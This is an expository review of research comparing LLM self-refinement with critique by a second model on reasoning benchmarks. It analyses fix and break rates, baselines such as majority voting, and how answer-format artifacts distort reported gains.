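# Critique of a Language Model's Reasoning by Another Model, Compared with Self-Refinement

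## How critique and revision work, and how their effect is measured

When a large language model answers a question that takes several steps, it usually writes out the steps before giving an answer. These written steps are called its rationale, and they can contain errors such as a multiplication mistake, a misread condition or a false claim. One way to catch these errors is to have a model critique the finished rationale, then use the critique to produce a new answer. This is called self-refinement, or self-correction, when one model does all of it, and cross-model refinement when a different model writes the critique. Neither procedure changes the model itself. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classes both as "deliberative feedback", which steers a single answer, and distinguishes them from feedback that changes a model through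 training.

It is hard to determine whether critique by another model raises accuracy more than self-refinement does. The second model contributes knowledge of the subject as well as criticism, and the money spent on each extra model call could have been spent on a simpler method.

### One problem through the loop

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete exchange with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, about a word problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each, so she needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags and will spend $24. GPT-3.5 counted the absentees twice by first subtracting four from the 16 guests and then multiplying the remaining 12 by 0.75, which gave nine bags and a total of $18.

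The researchers then told the model to review its answer and find problems with it. In its critique, the model mistakenly retracted the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the question. But it also redid the calculation, subtracted the absentees only once, and reached the correct answer, $24. A third prompt asked for an improved answer, and the model repeated the $24. The model corrected its answer by re-solving the problem within the critique, even though it had misdiagnosed the error. Much of the difficulty in this field lies in distinguishing re-solving from effective criticism.

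The exchange has three roles. The author model (called the generator, solver or actor in other papers) wrote the first rationale, the critic said what was wrong with it, and the reviser wrote the new answer. Here GPT-3.5 played all three roles, as it did on another problem, which asked how much a man spends on yogurt over thirty days if he eats two a day and they are sold at four for $5. Its first answer, $75, was correct. When asked to find problems with that answer, the model wrote that it had made a mistake and ended with a wrong answer.

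Experimenters assign the roles in four main ways. The simplest, described above, is to request the critique in the same conversation, so the critic can see its own earlier reasoning. The second uses the same model in a new conversation that contains the work to be checked but not the conversation that produced it. Song (2026) proposed this in *Cross-Context Review*, on the theory that the earlier conversation anchors the reviewer to its first thoughts. It would also avoid what *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the self-correction blind spot, a model's tendency to miss errors in its own output that it corrects in someone else's.

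The evidence that reviewing in a fresh conversation helps is thin so far. Song had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script. On F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified, fresh review reached 28.6 per cent and ordinary same-conversation review 27.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a second review in the same conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) later compared these arrangements with review by other models on the same material, which includes no mathematics.

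In the third arrangement, a different model writes the critique and the author model revises. In the fourth, the different model also writes the new answer. The distinction matters because a second model that does the revising can ignore the rationale and solve the problem from scratch, in which case the final accuracy largely reflects its own ability. Leaving the revision to the author model only partly prevents this, since a critique can contain the finished answer, as the one about the gift bags did.

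### The questions

Most of the studies use a few public collections of questions with known answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems like Christina's. A standard solution takes two to eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes MATH, a harder collection of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with one final answer that a program can check. These competitions include AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). Each AIME paper has fifteen questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

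The other three are not about mathematics. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require the reader to work out the intermediate steps. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would help little.

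### Why researchers brought in a second model

The current form of the critique-and-revision loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model alternates between giving feedback on its answer and revising it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks such as dialogue, where GPT-4's score for preferred responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Mathematics scores barely changed, with GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1 per cent, ChatGPT going from 74.8 to 75.0 and GPT-4 from 92.9 to 93.1. The feedback was the weak point, since ChatGPT's feedback for 94 per cent of the maths problems was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

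Huang and colleagues found that several earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so correct answers were never changed. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 75.8 to 89.7 on CommonsenseQA. Without it, every model they tried lost accuracy. GPT-4 fell on GSM8K from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one round and to 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 fell on CommonsenseQA from 75.8 to 38.1 in a single round, probably because the wrong options there are all somewhat relevant and a request to find fault encourages the model to switch to another one. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, started at 62.0 on GSM8K and scored between 43.5 and 58.0 after one round, depending on the wording of the prompt. No wording the researchers tried raised a model's accuracy above its starting point.

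Huang and colleagues also showed that a weak first prompt can make revision look more effective than it is. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using a long list of given words, and revision raised coverage from 44 to 67 per cent. But the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all the words. When they added that instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8 per cent, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1 per cent.

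*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model that improved its answers on general tasks through feedback it had merely been prompted to give. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, tasks with a reliable outside signal such as a code interpreter, and models with large-scale training in correction. The survey identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models revise well enough when they are reliably told what is wrong. A second model was an obvious possible source of better feedback, especially if it doesn't share the first model's blind spots. Kamoi and colleagues caution, however, that an experiment with two models cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers, only whether the final answers are better than those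 obtained some other way.

### Fixing and breaking

Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers. Let *f*, the fix rate, be the share of wrong first answers that are right after revision, and *b*, the break rate, the share of right first answers that are wrong after it. A fraction 1 − *b* of the right answers survives and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones joins them, so

accuracy after revision = *A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*f*.

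Revision therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − *A*)*f* exceeds *Ab*. This condition holds for any procedure scored before and after on the same questions, regardless of how the models work. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of it, with measurements for eleven models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B fixed 44.9 per cent of its errors and broke 8.3 per cent of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers, 3.2 per cent, and fixed 23.9 per cent of its errors, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent because it had so few errors to fix.

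Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) expresses the same point as a break-even condition, in which *f* must exceed *b* multiplied by *A*/(1 − *A*). That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent.

Suppose we compare two critics, and the second model is much better at correcting errors and only slightly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Fix rate | Break rate | Change at *A* = 0.80 | Change at *A* = 0.95 |
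|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 0.25 | 0.04 | +1.8 points | −2.55 points |
| Critique by a second model | 0.40 | 0.05 | +4.0 points | −2.75 points |

When first accuracy is 80 per cent, critique by the second model raises accuracy by more than twice as much as self-critique does. Self-critique stops helping at a first accuracy of about 86 per cent, and the second model stops helping at about 89. Beyond these points each lowers accuracy, and from just under 94 per cent upwards the second model lowers it more, though only slightly more at 95. Two studies using the same two critics could therefore disagree about which is better simply because one used harder questions.

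The break-even accuracy is *f*/(*f* + *b*). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that the chance of a right answer to a single question also converges to this value over repeated rounds, wherever it starts, if each round uses only the latest answer and the two rates stay constant. If the rates in the example applied to every question, repeated self-critique would lower a model's accuracy from 95 per cent towards 86.

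Fix and break rates vary with the model and the prompt, so rates from one study can't be applied to another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that its strongest model, a DeepSeek model with 94 per cent accuracy, fixed 16.7 per cent of its errors, compared with 26.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29.1 per cent for a Claude model, presumably because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors instead of just asking it the question again, its fix rate on GSM8K rose by three points, but its break rate rose from 8.3 to 22.3 per cent. By the identity, that turns a gain of seven points into a loss of about two.

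When revision makes an answer worse, the cause usually seems to be a critic that finds faults where there are none. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, tracked self-correction in five models and counted 342 answers that got worse and 233 that got better. In 69.6 per cent of the cases that got worse, the model had criticised a correct answer. Self-correction did the most harm on the easy questions.

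When a paper reports only total accuracy before and after revision, readers can't tell how many wrong answers were fixed and how many right ones were broken. Reitich worked backwards from Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 result on 200 questions, where 191 answers were right at first and 183 were right after one round. The revision must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers, but it may have fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong ones, so the fix rate is unknown. Even with complete records, that rate would rest on only nine questions. Any comparison of critics has the same problem on a benchmark where the author model already gets nearly every question right.

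### What has changed since 2023

The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, that language models cannot yet self-correct their reasoning, no longer holds for newer models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that self-correction raised average accuracy on every benchmark they used. The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, where revision corrected about two thirds of the errors and made almost no correct answers wrong.

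Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are less reassuring than the totals suggest. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent on the multiple-choice part, but it abandoned 63 per cent of the answers it had first got right. Its score still rose because it had few right answers to lose and corrected more wrong ones. The study did not compare this gain with the gain from a plain second attempt or a vote.

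*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covers 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 tests on GSM8K and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent. The starting figure is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0 per cent for the previous version of the model. Many of the first answers in Zhang's test were probably cut short or in a form that the scoring program could not read.

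A scoring program counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so a revision that only restates the same answer in a readable format is recorded as a fix. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated the effect of changes in format from that of changes in content. Where a noticeable share of first answers was unreadable, format changes accounted for more of the apparent effect of self-correction than content changes did. In five tests on two very large models, the apparent gain was up to 27.5 points, and none of it came from questions where both the first and revised answers were readable. Scoring can also understate the benefit of revision when a long revision hits the length limit before reaching its answer. A comparison between two critics has the same problem if one critic's feedback leads to more readable answers.

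### The baselines a fair test needs

A rise from first answer to revised answer does not yet show that the critique did anything. Three comparisons are needed to find out.

One baseline is the critic's accuracy when it answers alone. Reitich gave Mistral, a small open model, Llama 3.2's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent, but Llama 3.2 scores 83.8 per cent on its own, so using Llama's answers directly would have achieved nearly all of the gain. With the roles reversed, Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. The experiment used solutions rather than critiques, but a critique that contains an answer can have the same effect.

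Another comparison is revision without a critique, in which the reviser gets only the question and the first answer. The seven points that Llama3-8B gained in Yang and colleagues' test came from this procedure, since their standard prompt only asked the question again. In an experiment with a written critique, only a gain above that figure can be attributed to the critique. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for planning, logic, code and text, but not for mathematics.

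The last comparison is with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls. The author model answers the question several times, and the most common answer wins. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, one round of self-correction takes three calls and two rounds take five, so the matching votes are among three and five initial answers. They ran such a comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7 per cent of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2 per cent and a majority vote reached 85.3 per cent. With nine, debate reached 83.0 per cent and the vote 88.2 per cent.

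Kamoi and colleagues' checklist for claims that correction beats other methods includes a comparison in which the methods use similar amounts of computation. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, as Song acknowledges, because models differ in size and critiques differ in length. If the critic takes ten times as much computation to run as the author model, one critique uses as much as sampling ten more answers for a vote.

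## Direct comparisons of self-critique and critique by another model

In a direct comparison, the model that wrote a set of rationales and a different model would each criticise them, and the original model would revise them using each critique separately. Few studies do exactly this. Most also change something else, such as the number of answers being considered or the model that writes the final answer. Factors other than the choice of critic account for much of the wide margin by which the earliest results seem to favour outside critique.

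### Peer review between chat models

In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023) modelled their procedure on academic publishing. Three agents each answer a question. Each agent then reviews the other two solutions one at a time, commenting on the steps and rating its confidence in those comments from 1 to 10. After seeing the other solutions and the reviews, each agent revises its own answer, and a majority vote among the three revised answers decides the result.

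The three agents in the main experiments are copies of one model, GPT-3.5. The reviewer therefore differs from the author only in having happened to write a different solution. These are the accuracies on five of the ten datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset | Single answer | Self-correction | Majority vote | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 75.3 | 74.1 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 77.3 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
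| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 58.3 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.1 | 57.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 66.1 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 69.8 |

Peer review beats self-correction by 7 to 12 points on the three maths sets, 17 on StrategyQA and 31 on ARC-Challenge. But the largest gaps arise because self-correction did badly, and peer review also ends in a vote, which raises accuracy by itself. Compared with a vote among unrevised answers, peer review gains 1.4 to 3.8 points on the maths sets, 1.6 on StrategyQA and 0.8 on ARC-Challenge. It also takes twelve model calls per question (three answers, six reviews and three revisions). In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 started from a similar accuracy and reached 88.2 per cent on GSM8K with a vote among only nine answers.

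Xu and colleagues also hid the other agents' solutions during revision, so that each agent saw only the reviews of its own solution. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, at 82.8 per cent. StrategyQA accuracy dropped to 67.0 per cent, below both the plain vote and the 69.4 per cent that the agents reached in a debate, where they exchange solutions but no reviews. Seeing only reviews led to better results than seeing only solutions on most of the ten datasets, but not on StrategyQA.

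The researchers had different models review each other only in a smaller test on GSM8K, with two agents at a time. They recorded the difference in accuracy between the two models and their "diversity", meaning how often their first answers differed.

| Pair | Accuracy gap | Answers that differ | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) and GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 2.8 | 35.4% | 72.6 → 80.0 | 75.4 → 77.8 |
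| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) and Claude Instant 1.2 | 10.0 | 31.4% | 75.4 → 83.0 | 85.4 → 86.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8% | 85.4 → 86.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 |

They conclude that models help each other most when they are about equally capable and often disagree, but they base this on only three pairs. The two Claude models disagreed less, but they also had only about half as many errors left to correct as the two versions of GPT-3.5, which would have limited their gains anyway. GPT-3.5 gained 7.6 points from Claude Instant's reviews but finished at 83.0 per cent, below the 85.4 that Claude Instant scored unaided. The March version of GPT-3.5 finished at 80.0 per cent, clearly above both starting scores in its pair, but three copies of the June version reached 81.8 just by voting.

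### Does the critic have to be the stronger model?

In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) separately measured how well models judge answers and how well they correct them. They collected about 3,800 answers that eight models gave to questions from 15 datasets, including GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Then they asked 17 models whether each answer was right and scored the verdicts by F1.

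Stronger models were better critics, and weak models' answers were easier to judge. Lin and colleagues suggest that weak models make more obvious mistakes. The scoring probably contributes too, because F1 here measures how well a critic flags wrong answers, and a high F1 is easier to get when more answers are wrong. A critic that flagged answers by tossing a coin would score about 0.62 on a model that is wrong 80 per cent of the time, but 0.33 on one that is wrong 25 per cent of the time.

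This problem doesn't arise when two critics judge the same answers. In that comparison, some models that were worse at answering the questions judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, and a few did better. So a second model might be a useful critic even if it is worse at answering the questions itself. However, Lin and colleagues measured only the verdicts in this comparison, and an answer correctly judged to be wrong may still be revised incorrectly.

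Their results were discouraging when the critic also wrote the corrected answer. Of the answers supplied to the models, 48.4 per cent were right. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 raised this to 70.0 per cent and GPT-3.5 to 51.2 per cent. Both models did better when they simply answered the questions, without a supplied answer or their own critique of it, with GPT-4 scoring 74.3 per cent and GPT-3.5 62.7 per cent. On maths, correction improved on the supplied answers only for models that could already answer more than 41 per cent of the questions directly.

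In *Cross-Refine*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) scored the quality of written explanations, not the accuracy of answers. The author model explains an answer, the critic gives feedback and suggests its own explanation, and the author model then revises its original. Three open models (Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B) were tested in every combination of author and critic. The tasks were answering commonsense questions, explaining the logical relation between two sentences, and checking medical facts.

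Cross-Refine beat Self-Refine on the first two tasks. However, the procedures differ in more than which model is the critic, because Self-Refine lacks the suggested explanation. The researchers also ran the full Cross-Refine procedure with each model as its own critic, and this achieved much of the improvement. On the commonsense questions, Qwen2's score on an automatic measure that deducts points for mistakes rose from −4.38 with Self-Refine to −2.20 when it criticised itself under the Cross-Refine procedure. Llama3's score rose from −5.64 to −2.16.

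Human raters found no consistent advantage for an outside critic either. They rated the coherence of Qwen2's commonsense explanations 4.40 out of 5 when Qwen2 was the critic, 3.80 when Mixtral was and 3.65 when Llama3 was. Llama3's explanations scored lowest with its own critique (4.05) and higher with Qwen2's (4.19) and Mixtral's (4.50). With ten questions and two raters per explanation, these differences could easily be noise. On the medical questions, pairs of different models generally did worse than Self-Refine, perhaps because none of the models knew enough medicine to give good advice.

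Wang and colleagues also found that the wording of the revised explanation was usually closer to the critic's suggestion than to the author model's first attempt. The author model may therefore be doing little more than adopting the critic's answer.

### When the critic receives someone else's solution

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested self-critique and cross-model critique on much broader material, and their results are the most likely to mislead a casual reader. They tested six models on 2,093 questions from eight datasets. Five are mathematical, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. The other three are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, part of GPQA, and MMLU-STEM, which has exam questions in science and technical subjects.

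Each model first answers the questions directly. For self-critique, the model then receives its own solution with a prompt that says a student wrote it. The model checks the steps in order, stops at the first error, and writes a corrected solution from that point. Cross-critique uses the same prompt, but the solution comes from a set that the researchers collected beforehand. In both cases the critic also revises the solution, so the model that wrote the original has no chance to reject a bad critique.

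One of their examples shows self-critique working as intended. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn and Shawn takes 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The model's first solution gave Dennis and Edward 2.5 lawns each, rounded both down to 2, added Shawn's 5 and got 9. The critique pointed out that the men are working together, so part-finished lawns count towards the total. It added their rates instead, which comes to one lawn every 12 minutes, and got the correct answer of 10.

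Such successes were in the minority for most models. Self-critique lowered average accuracy for five of the six models, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and raised it by 3.3 points for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Tang and colleagues report gains from cross-critique for all six, ranging from 5.1 points for GPT-4o to 15.6 for o1-mini.

These gains cannot be set beside the self-critique figures, because the starting points differ. Self-critique starts from the model's own accuracy. Cross-critique starts from the accuracy of the stock, which the researchers built to be half right and half wrong. The comparison that matters to a user is with the critic's score when it just answers the questions:

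| Model | Alone | After self-critique | After critique of a supplied solution | Supplied solution compared with alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | −3.5 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 | +6.3 |

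Four of the six models did worse when given another solution to criticise than when given the question alone. The reported gains are measured against the accuracy of the supplied solutions. Qwen2.5-72B's reported gain is 7.2 points, but it would have been 14 if the model had ignored those solutions and answered every question itself. On GSM8K its reported gain is 38.6 points, to 88.6 per cent, but it scores 96.7 per cent on the same questions unaided, so reading other solutions lowered its score by about eight points.

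The results for single datasets fit this explanation well. On College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, every model scored under 50 per cent alone and did better with a supplied solution. On GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, every model scored above 50 per cent alone, and all except o1-mini did worse with one. Supplied solutions therefore tended to help where they were more accurate than the critic working alone. On College Math, the final scores ran from 49.1 to 52.7 per cent, almost the same as the accuracy of the supplied solutions. The critics' right answers on that dataset came mostly from those solutions, and on balance their criticism added very little.

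#### Fixing and breaking supplied solutions

Tang and colleagues stress that models fixed far more errors in cross-critique than in self-critique, but there were also far fewer errors to fix in self-critique. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, models corrected wrong solutions on 30 to 45 per cent of all questions in cross-critique, compared with typically under 5 per cent in self-critique. Half of the solutions supplied for cross-critique were wrong, whereas Llama-3.1-70B got only 6.6 per cent of the GSM8K questions wrong, so it could not have fixed more than that in self-critique.

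A model's own wrong answers are on questions it has just failed, whereas most of the wrong GSM8K solutions in the stock were on questions these critics can solve. A critic could therefore correct those solutions by re-solving the problem, without understanding the mistake.

Three of the models were also tested on only wrong solutions, which gives proper fix rates. They fixed 74 to 85 per cent on GSM8K and about half on MATH, but under 20 per cent on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The datasets rank in roughly the same order by how well the models solve them alone.

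Critics also made many correct solutions wrong, especially on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where this happened on 15 to 30 per cent of all questions. Since only half of the supplied solutions were correct, critics spoiled roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the correct ones. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-72B started with a set of solutions that was exactly half correct and ended with 26.8 per cent correct, well below the 38.9 per cent it scores on its own.

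The researchers selected solutions in a way that made correct ones more likely to be broken. When several models had answered a question correctly, they used the weakest model's solution, because its steps would often be vague or even mistaken. A critic may be right to object to such a step even though the final answer is correct. For wrong solutions, they used the strongest model that had erred, whose mistakes come with more detailed reasoning. This selection makes the test harder for critics, but the break rates are probably higher than they would be with ordinary drafts.

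The stock of solutions includes some written by Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, which also served as critics. Because the strongest models supplied the wrong solutions, some of the "cross-critique" by these two was probably critique of their own mistakes.

#### Is o1-mini an exception?

Only o1-mini gained from self-critique on average, and its gain came from two datasets. Its score rose from 68.1 to 87.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, and from 20.1 to 44.1 per cent on College Math. The other five models scored 87 to 94 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 40 to 46 per cent on College Math, so o1-mini's starting scores are strangely low for a model that beat all of them on GPQA and OlympiadBench.

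The format of o1-mini's answers is a likely reason for its apparent fixes after self-critique. The first prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, while the critique prompt gave a detailed template for the whole response, including the sentence with the final answer. If o1-mini often left out the box at first, many of the apparent fixes were only right answers restated in a readable form. After self-critique, its scores on both datasets are in line with those of the other models. The published accuracies are not enough to confirm this explanation.

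Without these two datasets, o1-mini loses an average of 2.9 points from self-critique, similar to the other models' losses. If we replace its two odd starting scores with its scores after self-critique, its average accuracy without critique becomes 64.7 per cent, and the advantage of critiquing supplied solutions shrinks to less than a point. The evidence that o1-mini can correct itself is stronger in maths, where it also gained 4.8 points on GSM8K, 10.1 on MATH and 6.4 on OlympiadBench. It lost 23.1 points on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM.

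Answer format may also explain some of the losses. After self-critique, Qwen2.5-72B-Math's accuracy fell from 86.3 to 50.7 per cent on MMLU-STEM but only from 94.3 to 93.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge, which is also multiple-choice. Poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The critique prompt introduces every question as a maths problem, which may have led models to end with a number when the scoring program expected an option letter.

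### What self-correction adds in later tests

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven correction methods on newer models, with about 100 questions per dataset. None of its experiments used another model as critic, but the results show how strong self-critique has become and are much more favourable to it than those of Tang and colleagues.

Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5 to 91.7 per cent, on MATH from 75.1 to 81.8 and on AQuA from 61.2 to 69.5, but on CommonsenseQA only from 80.0 to 81.1. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its first answer, had similar results on maths but lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 1.4 points. A version of Reflexion in which the model reflects on its attempt without outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonsenseQA.

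The GSM8K gain is relative to a plain prompt. The models averaged 92.0 per cent, slightly higher than with Self-Refine, when Tie and colleagues asked them to reason step by step with no correction. On MATH and AQuA, Self-Refine improved on the plain prompt but step-by-step prompting did not.

Their most striking result is on GPQA, where Self-Refine more than doubled accuracy, from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent. The starting figure is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-72B started at 9.9 per cent, although it scored 38.9 on GPQA questions in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Unless the models had to answer without seeing the options, something other than their knowledge of science must have lowered the first scores. Gains from such low starting scores are very weak evidence about self-correction.

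Tie and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct separate sets of right and wrong answers. On AQuA, with Chain-of-Verification, it fixed 36.0 per cent of the wrong answers and broke 8.0 per cent of the right ones. At these rates, the fixes and new errors cancel out when initial accuracy is about 82 per cent. Claude's accuracy on AQuA without correction is 81.3 per cent, so correction would have left its score almost unchanged.

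Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have less to gain. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks, with slight gains on CommonsenseQA, GPQA and MATH and slight losses elsewhere. Tie and colleagues suggest that such a model has already checked its work by the time it answers. It also started at 95.1 per cent on GSM8K, which left little room for improvement. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most datasets. However, it started at only 63.4 per cent on GSM8K, far below much smaller models, so its gains may again be partly due to format.

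On harder problems, the results for reasoning models are similar. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that on the 2025 AIME problems, self-critique either slightly improved the accuracy of majority voting or lowered it for QwQ, a DeepSeek reasoning model and Qwen2.5-72B. For QwQ with 32 samples, self-critique improved accuracy by about 0.4 points, while a separate model trained as a critic improved it by 1.5.

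Small models can still benefit from an explicit critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares repeated revision with and without a critique step, and the critique helped in most settings. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 44.9 to 47.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and from 65.0 to 67.5 per cent on problems from the AMC, another American school competition. If the AMC test is the usual set of forty problems, that gain is a single question.

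### The same drafts under different reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) comes closest to the comparison described at the start of this section. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Three reviewers read the same solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer either accepted a solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Gemini revised its solution once.

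| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini itself | 58% | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Review by gpt-oss-20b led to a higher score than self-review because it fixed three more wrong answers and broke three fewer correct ones. But the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.238), and Tanveer does not claim that the outside reviewer is better for accuracy. The gain over no review is significant for gpt-oss-20b but not for self-review.

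The reviewers' behaviour differs much more clearly than the final scores. Gemini caught more of its own errors than the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, did, but only because it rejected more than half of the answers it read, including 18 of its 52 correct ones. gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models fail at self-critique mainly by being too lenient, as ChatGPT was in the original Self-Refine experiments.

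Gemini's false alarms did little damage because Gemini, as the author model, ignored most of them. It kept its right answer in 15 of the 18 cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. In one of these, it changed the answer from 17 to 7 after its review raised the possibility that the 17 sets of three points might not all give different circles, citing a theorem about a circle through nine points of a triangle. If Gemini had replaced all 18 right answers with wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen to 43 per cent. When the critic also writes the final answer, as in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the original author cannot reject false alarms.

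The result for gpt-oss-20b has several limitations. A usage limit cut off 16 per cent of its reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this lowers the number of errors it caught, but it could also lower the number of false alarms. All reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The experiment did not test gpt-oss-20b on the problems alone, so we can't tell whether its critiques did more than pass on its own answers. The arrangement also used about 3,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem, compared with 2,200 for self-review and under 700 for a single answer. For the same number of tokens, Gemini could have produced five answers and taken a vote.

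### Where maths and commonsense differ

On both kinds of question, self-critique does harm mainly by changing right answers to wrong ones, and critique by another model looks best when compared with a self-critic that performs badly. The size of the harm has varied widely. In 2023, self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's score by about one point on GSM8K, 13 on StrategyQA and 28 on ARC-Challenge. Newer models no longer lose this much. Apart from o1-mini, those that Tang and colleagues tested lost between 0.8 and 3.0 points on ARC-Challenge. In Tie and colleagues' experiments, Self-Refine made little difference on CommonsenseQA and raised scores on the maths sets by five to eight points.

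One plausible reason for the difference is that a critic can recompute the steps in a maths rationale, but not a claim about where people usually keep their umbrellas. It can only assess whether such a claim is plausible, and a prompt to look for faults can easily make that assessment wrong. This would also limit what a second model can contribute on commonsense questions, unless it has relevant information that the author model lacks.

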